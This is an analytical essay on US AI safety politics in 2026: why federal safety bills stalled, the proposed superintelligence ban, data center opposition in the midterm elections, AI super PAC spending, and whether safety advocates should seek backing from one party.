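Trump returned to voluntary measures on September 29, when he and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and suggested that laws might follow "over time." Asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, praised the industry's own controls and did not commit to any bill.

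### Why the federal safety bills stalled

The House's bipartisan task force of 2024 agreed on 85 recommendations partly because its members had to give up so little to agree. Its 253-page report came out weeks before that Congress ended, and it left open whether federal law should override state laws. "There was a real bipartisan push to do something," Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought Trump's hands-off approach then set Congress back. But the members would have had to settle the question of state laws whoever was president.

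Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan tried to settle it in June 2026 with a 269-page draft that combined the three-year override of state laws with audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan later said the bill should "just be the start," but critics had no guarantee that Congress would pass a second law.

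Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal left that bargain out of their bill, which would require developers to let the Energy Department test advanced models before release, including for loss of human control. Hawley told Roll Call in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. The bill offered nothing to Republicans whose main goal was to override state laws, and Trump opposed new restrictions.

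The Senate talks led by Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, had the best chance of producing action. Their draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The draft would also override state laws on certain AI risks (Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

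The July break-ins and the industry's warnings had made the subject urgent. Technology executives were asking for rules (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, PBS News, 2026), and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. Cantwell had just voiced her concerns in public, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted a "rocky road ahead." By September 29 the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

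Thune had no finished text to bring to a vote. Majority leaders often kill popular bills by denying them floor time, but he was helping to write this one. The text was unfinished partly because senators had little time. Stan reported that Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. That left only a few weeks before senators went home to campaign. Trump also suggested on September 14 that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and negotiators have less reason to make painful concessions over a bill that the president is likely to veto.

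On the day the talks stalled, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz blocked the bill. He said that it gave the board and the department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges," and that any federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

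Warner is unlikely to have expected his request to succeed, because the bill didn't yet have a number. The request put Cruz on record as blocking safety rules five weeks before an election, which may have been part of Warner's aim. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had planned to use the same shortcut two weeks earlier for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and was unlikely in the weeks after them.

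Democrats also produced competing plans. Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). More proposals can mean more interest, but they also let legislators show concern without supporting anyone else's bill.

### The superintelligence ban

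The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than the other bills. Its lead sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty," according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

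The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. Some people would say today's best models already meet this definition, so the bill could prohibit much more than its title suggests. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear.

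Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree on far milder rules. A few employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. So far, the populist alliance against superintelligence has been more successful at public events than in Congress. Bannon supports a ban but has no vote in Congress, and neither of the bill's lead sponsors is a Republican.

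A bill like this could still help a milder one, because companies that fear a ban may accept audits to avoid it. It could also do harm if Republicans came to associate every safety rule with Sanders. Nobody can yet tell which effect is stronger.

### Which kinds of rules get through

The laws that passed mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and they let companies decide when to release a product. Most of the stalled bills would have let the government delay a release, inspect a company's models or stop states from making their own rules. Companies oppose delays and inspections, and many Democrats and some Republicans oppose blocking state rules.

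Cost to the industry explains most of this pattern, but not all of it. Utah's bill would have cost companies little, but it failed partly because Trump opposed it. Some of the world's richest companies wanted the federal ban on state laws, which failed partly because governors opposed it. Public attention explains less. The state safety laws passed when few people were paying attention, and the federal talks stalled when concern was at its highest. That doesn't mean attention hurts a bill, because the state laws also faced easier procedures and had the support of Democratic governments.

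Incident reporting may be the easiest rule for Congress to agree on. California and New York already require it, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act includes it, and Warner's bill would require reports within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. A federal version would cost companies little and wouldn't let anyone block a model. But Republicans would probably ask for preemption of state laws in exchange. If they got it, states would lose stronger laws in return for a rule that two of the largest states already have.

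Newsweek reported that by early December 2026, Representatives Beyer, George Whitesides (a California Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican) were starting a House caucus on AI safety for the next Congress, though a caucus can't write laws or force a vote. It also reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it."

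Cantwell, who wanted stronger terms, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January, so she will probably control the first draft. She will no longer need Cruz's agreement to hold a committee vote. But she will still need at least four Republican votes to get a bill past a filibuster, and many Republicans want to override the state laws she has spent two years defending.

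## What did the 2026 midterm elections show about AI as a voting issue?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, counts at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that Democrats took from Republicans. On the same day, voters in dozens of towns and counties rejected data centers, usually by large margins. Those votes show that people will act on their dislike of data centers when they can vote on them directly. It is much harder to show that AI decided any congressional race, and the election hardly tested support for AI safety regulation.

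### What voters said about their choice

About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

Pollsters also asked voters how much data centers had mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives exact figures from several surveys, including one by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for. The last row of the table comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

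| Survey | Question (paraphrased) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor were AI data centers? | About 1 in 4 crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot.ai, other half | Did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote at all? | 33% yes |
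| TrueDot.ai, late October | Which issue was most important in your vote? | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| NBC News poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |

The NBC and AP results nearly match, since about a quarter of voters in each called data centers crucial. NBC's share rises to a majority, 56 percent, only when it includes voters who called them a "major factor." Voters gave other issues these two ratings even more often. In the same exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

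TrueDot's experiment suggests that question wording can produce much of such a majority. The firm split its 1,952 registered voters at random, so the 24-point difference between the halves must come almost entirely from the wording. Many people will say an issue had some influence unless the question first gives them an easy way to say it had none. OpenAI, the sponsor, would benefit if data centers looked unimportant to voters, but a sponsor can't easily bias a comparison between two random halves of one sample.

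The CBS and NBC figures may also come from the same poll. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, and this time both reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community.

### Why data centers became a voting issue

Opposition to data centers grew quickly during 2026. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, a national poll of voters in July, found 63 percent opposed to data centers in or near their community, up 21 points from an earlier poll. Among all adults, Annenberg found that opposition rose from 49 percent early in the year to 61 percent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a Gallup poll, published in May, in which 7 in 10 adults were opposed and 48 percent were strongly opposed. The levels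 differ because the polls used different samples and questions, but Emerson and Annenberg each found a large increase between their own polls, so opposition probably did grow.

People who live near data centers complain about noise, lower property values, and heavy water and power use. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent for harm from AI, 15 percent for strain on the power grid and 13 percent for water. Lundry also cites a University of Houston poll in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Voters may be wrong about how much their bills would rise, but they will vote based on what they expect.

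Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation, based on an April poll. It found that support for a data center depended most on whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live. Power bills can affect that judgment, as can noise, traffic and a feeling of having had no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves.

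Lundry concluded that 2026 was an election about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. Unlike grocery prices, a data center is something residents can vote against if they think it will raise their bills. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. About 80 percent of voters voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

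Wilmington's four votes were among 47 local measures that Lundry tracked in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reported that data centers lost 40 of 41 measures, and Reason reported 39 of 41. Lundry's list includes nine measures whose text did not use the words "data center," which the other counts may have left out. In all three counts, data centers lost at least 95 percent of the measures.

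| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule, such as a required public vote | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

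These landslides involved only about 260,000 votes in total, and places that hold such votes probably already have a dispute over a data center, so the results aren't representative of the country. The exit polls did find similar opposition nationwide, but voters' views also depend on how close the data centers are. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

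### Where the super PAC money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan. The money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is an important backer, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public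 First $1 million.

Published totals vary with the dates and groups they cover. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. These add up to about $61 million, so the other $18 million was presumably Public First's general election spending or money from groups that only Tech Influence Watch counts. Elon Musk gave more than $400 million during the midterms, five times what the AI super PACs spent, but his donations had little to do with AI policy.

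The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where one candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million.) Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

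Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for writing a safety law, as a warning to others. But the winner also wanted AI safety rules, so the result isn't evidence that voters there objected to them. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and its candidate still lost, which suggests that spending in support of a safety advocate doesn't guarantee a win. One primary with several candidates can't show how much difference either side's spending made.

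In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. This was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election race. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and won.

Most of Leading the Future's other general election money went to safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on safe seats can earn a future member's goodwill, but it makes a network's win rate almost meaningless. The losses are hard to interpret too. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, but that is to be expected in a year when Democrats won most of the close races.

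Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI regulation. The advertisements therefore did little to test what voters thought of it. Leading the Future's choice is easy to understand, since light regulation is unpopular, but Public First's is more surprising because polls show broad support for its position. Its strategists may have concluded that other subjects would move more votes.

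### Did AI decide any races?

Democrats won several important races after campaigning against data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) cites the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, data center hot spots that Republicans had long controlled. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio." A memo from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck.

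Brown beat Husted by about five points. For data centers to account for that result through vote switching alone, the issue would have had to move at least 2.5 percent of all voters from Husted to Brown. That is possible in a state with 21 local data center measures, some of which may also have raised turnout. But only 3 percent of voters nationally ranked data centers first in October, and many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

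A general swing against the president's party explains more of the result. About 4 in 10 voters meant their vote for Congress as opposition to Trump, while just under 2 in 10 meant it as support, according to a second PBS News article on the AP Voter Poll. Voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026). It is therefore hard to learn much from a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Voters angry with Republicans would probably have preferred Democrats on data centers whatever either party had proposed.

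CBS News wrote that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted Democratic. But this could have happened even if the issue changed no votes. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, the opponents of data centers would include 87 Democrats and 62 Republicans, so 58 percent of them would have voted Democratic.

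Campaigns clearly thought the technology industry was a useful subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about it in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October, and put the spending at about $60 million by some estimates. It had found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so the widespread use suggests that the tests went well. But Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, and it counted any mention of "big tech," "surveillance" or children's online safety. Many of the advertisements linked technology companies to high prices, Trump's donors or tax breaks, so any votes they won may have had little to do with AI.

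However, Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, reported that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggested that Democrats had trouble standing out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. The choice of races could also explain the difference. Tech Oversight found its messages in every toss-up race for governor and 86 percent of toss-up Senate races, and candidates in toss-up races usually get a smaller share of the vote than candidates in safe seats, whatever they advertise.

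Researchers could better estimate how proposed data centers affected votes by comparing similar places with and without one, a comparison that national exit polls don't allow. For example, if towns with a proposal swung 10 points toward Democrats and comparable towns without one swung 8, the proposals might account for the 2-point difference.

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the election. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although the candidate it spent the most on had lost in June. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) likewise thought that voter anger had helped Democrats in key races and that the industry's super PACs had struggled. People who play down the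 issue cite the 3 percent figures, and operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that campaign attacks on data centers were performing poorly. There is less disagreement about whether the industry's spending worked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The evidence best fits Lundry's reading. Data centers were a real issue in many races and probably helped some Democrats, but people voted mainly on prices, corruption and Trump.

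### From data centers to safety rules

People who oppose a nearby data center may not object to AI itself. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one. But only 27 percent wanted companies to pause advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and nearly 55 percent wanted development to continue. So at least 13 percent of the group opposed a nearby data center without favoring a pause, which is about a third of those who opposed one. However, a pause is a much stronger measure than testing, and some who rejected it may still want the regulations.

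The local measures give another reason for doubt. Proposals to stop data centers won easily, while the five procedural rules averaged only 51 percent. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. It was the restrictive side's only defeat on Lundry's list. AI safety bills mostly consist of procedures such as audits, reports and tests, which may excite voters just as little. Five votes in small communities are weak evidence for this, especially because none of the five rules mentioned data centers, whereas an AI bill could name the danger it addresses.

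Some of the anger could carry over to frontier AI, since people who think politicians ignored them and sided with rich companies might say the same about it. Environmental worry about AI itself is also growing. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53 percent of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September, up from 41 percent a year earlier. But rules on water, power and electricity prices could satisfy many of these people without requiring anyone to test a model.

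Local opposition to data centers could still affect AI development without any safety law. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned before the election that defeats for candidates who favored data centers might lead to more moratoriums and threaten investment in AI. Unless companies built data centers elsewhere, they would have less computing power for training models. This could slow the industry, but it would not make the models it releases safer.

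### Did the campaign divide the parties?

Democrats used the issue far more than Republicans did. Tech Oversight counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns with advertisements about the industry. These 153 campaigns were spread across 136 races, so candidates of both parties must have used the subject in roughly 17 of them. Brookings noted that candidates in both parties were campaigning against data centers.

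By Election Day, the parties' voters were 25 points apart on having a data center in their community, a larger division than earlier reports of majority opposition in both parties suggested. The advertisements may not have caused it, because opposition had already grown faster among Democrats by the summer, before most of the fall campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a summer poll for Politico in which 53 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 33 percent of Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home. (The pollster, also called Public First, is separate from the super PAC network.) The summer and Election Day questions differ too much to show whether the gap widened afterward. Democratic candidates may have been responding to their voters' views as much as shaping them.

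Republican voters were also slow to take Trump's side. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that the backlash had led him to defend the industry by late August. Yet 62 percent of Republicans in the exit poll opposed a local data center. The readiness to follow Trump that Barber and Pope found may be weaker when people can judge an issue by its effects on their own street or electric bill.

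The campaign could do more to divide voters over AI safety, where they have no such experience to rely on. Republicans might react as Merkley and Stecula thought many had reacted to Democrats' warnings about climate change. A Republican who spent the fall of 2026 watching advertisements that tied AI companies to Trump's donors could see a later bill on model testing as part of the same attack. At least one group, the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, tried to avoid this by running advertisements against candidates of both parties over their positions on AI.

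## Should supporters of AI safety rules avoid partisan backing or seek it?

After the midterms, Democrats offered supporters of AI safety rules more help than Republicans did. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that voters had backed guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series ran an essay by Nathaniel Moran on how Republicans could help the country win the AI race safely. Supporters of safety rules disagree about whether to embrace Democratic backing, because doing so could lose them Republican help.

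### The case for staying out of party politics

One argument for avoiding partisan backing is that Democrats cannot pass AI legislation alone. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the day after the election, Hashim (2026) thought strong AI legislation was now much more likely. But Democrats are still at least four votes short of overcoming a Senate filibuster, and Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Leicht concludes in *The Flood*, an essay on political money, that senators of every kind must be able to explain an AI bill to their own constituents.

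That arithmetic requires four Republican senators, though, not a majority of Republican voters. Democrats might win those four votes by conceding something else, such as preemption. The constraint could also end in January 2029 if a Democratic president takes office with a Senate majority willing to abolish the filibuster, which takes only a simple majority. They could then pass AI rules without any Republican votes, but that may be too late if dangerous systems arrive sooner.

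Some advocates also fear that one party will come to oppose all AI safety rules, citing gun control as a warning. In 1977, members who wanted the National Rifle Association to fight gun control took it over at its annual meeting in Cincinnati, and gun policy later became a matter of party identity. But most voters in both parties still want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders, so some rules can stay popular despite a deep partisan division. How much a division over AI would matter therefore depends on how much regulation AI needs. A divided Congress might still pass requirements for incident reports and safety tests if those are enough, but one hostile party could block the power to halt development if preventing a catastrophe requires it.

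The remaining worry is that a new administration will reverse the rules. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it the job of promoting American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Some advocates think their movement should have insisted on Republican sponsors from the start, though executive orders don't have sponsors. The Trump administration did keep some of Biden's policies on high-risk uses of AI.

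Laws are harder to undo than executive orders. The Senate's 60-vote threshold, which makes an AI safety law hard to pass, would also make it hard to repeal, unlike the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, which the Senate could undo by simple majority. A president who opposed the law could still decline to enforce it.

### The case for taking a party's help

A party can supply a bloc of votes, donors and a reason to keep trying after a defeat. If it loses Congress, it can still act in the states it governs. Some advocates also argue that politicians can easily ignore an idea everybody likes, since none of them gains by fighting for it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 national policies. Because such agreement is so common, it can't by itself get a policy onto the agenda.

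Some major laws have passed with little or no help from the other party. No Republican voted for Barack Obama's health care law in 2010, and an attempt to repeal it in 2017 failed in the Senate, 49–51. The Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis, is a closer parallel to AI. It passed the Senate 60–39 in July 2010 with three Republican votes, so a mostly Democratic bill can regulate a powerful industry if a few Republicans join. But those three came from Massachusetts and Maine, and few Republican senators now represent states like those. A president can also weaken a law without getting it repealed. In early 2025, Trump's administration ordered the consumer finance agency that Dodd–Frank created to stop nearly all its work.

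In November 2025, The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* called AI a perfect "wedge issue" for Democrats, meaning one that separates the other party's voters from its leaders. It pointed to Georgia, where Democrats had just won about 60 percent of the vote against two Republican utility regulators after attacking deals for technology companies. But a wedge issue works only while Republican voters disagree with their leaders. If Democrats use AI so heavily that those voters side with their party, Democrats lose the wedge issue and safety rules lose Republican voters' support. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also wanted a political fight over AI, but they invited candidates of either party to lead it.

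Democrats may not be dependable allies either. In August 2026, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) said the party had no vision for AI. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize well-funded pro-AI groups. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column in which the journalist Casey Newton recalled that public anger at social media after 2016 never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation.

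A party also chooses the version of an issue that suits it. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI because it fit their older case against corporations, and that their proposal to halt data center construction would not achieve its purpose. Someone who thinks only a pause can prevent disaster may still prefer a flawed bill to no bill.

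Refusing a party's help might not prevent a partisan division. Saunders expects people to divide according to their existing views on technology and regulation once the parties make their positions clear. Some advocates likewise expect AI safety to be partisan by 2028 whatever they do. If they are right, staying neutral gives up Democrats' energy and only delays the division, though the delay could be valuable if Congress used it to pass a law.

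### Which kind of cross-party coalition?

Most organized supporters of safety rules say they want support from both parties. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action, whose network has a bipartisan PAC as well as arms for each party, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson has said the issue "transcends party labels" (Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels': Dems and GOP united in tackling unregulated tech advancements*).

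But there is more than one cross-party coalition to join. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed their compromise in June 2026, ARI, which Leicht describes as connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override of state laws and ignored the bill's safety provisions. ARI was protecting a coalition of labor unions, child safety groups and populists of both parties, most of whom would never trade state laws for a narrow bill on frontier AI. Leicht, who liked the compromise, worries that such advertisements discourage legislators from trying new ideas. ARI's allies could answer that they would have lost their best bargaining chip by giving up state laws too early.

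Leicht also thinks that advocacy draws more opposition when a few similar groups pay for nearly all of it, because opponents can attack them as a single faction. He would rather see many separate groups, some hawkish on China and others hostile to the technology industry, each making the case to its own side. This is plausible, but no such network has operated long enough to show whether it works.

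### Attention and division

Leicht opposes deliberately raising the salience of frontier safety. Once voters care about AI, he argues, they will blame it for unemployment and other troubles whatever their cause, and policy will follow the public mood. He sees public attention as useful for passing measures that could never pass quietly, such as large payments to displaced workers, and for blocking proposals. The coalition that defeated the ban on state AI laws ranged from Nashville musicians to Steve Bannon's audience, and its members had to agree only on what they opposed. Rules for frontier models need precision, so he would negotiate them away from public attention, as in the Secret Congress thesis.

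One objection to Leicht's plan for quiet negotiation is that AI companies have little reason to compromise when the public isn't paying attention. He answers that they should fear the harsher rules a populist movement would bring later. But companies will fear that movement only if they expect it to arrive, so his plan depends on other people campaigning publicly. He also concedes that his plan delays the public's say. He thinks elected officials are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge the result, but voters can do that only if they hear about it.

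Invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose a quiet bill has a 10 percent chance of reaching the Senate floor and, once there, a 60 percent chance of getting 60 votes, for an overall chance of 6 percent. A public campaign raises the chance of a floor vote to 50 percent but makes the bill look Democratic, which cuts the chance of getting 60 votes to 20 percent. The overall chance rises to 10 percent. If the chance of getting 60 votes had fallen below 12 percent, the campaign would have lowered the overall chance. Nobody knows the real figures, and a failed vote might also harden Republican opposition to the next bill.

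Public attention to an issue can grow without dividing voters by party. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that local candidates of both parties had won votes by campaigning for limits on AI's growth. Most Republicans still opposed having a data center nearby after a year of growing attention, although Democrats opposed it by a much wider margin. Children's online safety has drawn attention for years with less division.

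To find out whether the same is possible for AI safety, a pollster would have to ask the same people about one specific rule before and after a surge of attention. The AI Policy Institute's June result, in which 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported formal review of advanced models, is a rough starting point. If twice as many people in each party called AI very important to their vote a year later, while support for review stayed about the same, attention would have risen without the parties sorting. If support had instead moved to 90 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans, the parties would have sorted, with little change in total support.

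For the next two years, supporters would probably gain most by accepting Democratic votes while giving Republicans a visible share of the credit. Frances Lee's research suggests that the other party often opposes a bill because passing it would be a political success for the sponsor, and sharing the credit makes a bill less of a Democratic victory. This approach would work less well for a ban on superintelligence, which has almost no Republican support in Congress to protect.

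### Tests of messages and messengers

Advocates have proposed many ways to keep support broad, but researchers have tested few of them. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They showed voters five public statements about AI in random order, without saying who had made them. The table gives the national results. The shares who disagreed with the statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley come from The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site.

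| Source of the statement (hidden from voters) | Main claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% | 8% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man" and serves a rich elite | 44% | 18% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The country must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% | 21% |
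| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

The survey hid the speakers' names, so it compared the wording of their statements, not the speakers' influence. The comparison was also uneven, because Leo asks for so little that an opponent of every AI law could agree with him, while Andreessen's statement is full of superlatives. To measure the pope's influence, researchers would have to show his name to a random half of the sample.

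Invoking Pope Leo might not help with everyone. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* found that about eight in ten American Catholics liked him but split sharply by party over his conflict with Trump. When Leo warned about AI in May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dismissed it as "editorializing," according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). A co-founder of Anthropic attended the Vatican launch of Leo's letter on AI, and Institute for Family Studies' *How Freaked Out Should Silicon Valley Be by Pope Leo* put Leo on "Team Anthropic." Republicans who accept Trump's description of the company as "woke" could therefore hear Leo's religious message as partisan.

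The evidence for family messages is stronger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which gives some support to a national security argument aimed at Republicans.

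The method only ranks the messages against each other, because people had to pick a worst one even if all four persuaded them. It also didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or called Congress. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise AI's salience, and they hope that concern about jobs and children will also create demand for rules on catastrophic risk. They didn't test whether it would, and Congress could satisfy parents with a chatbot law that does nothing about frontier models.

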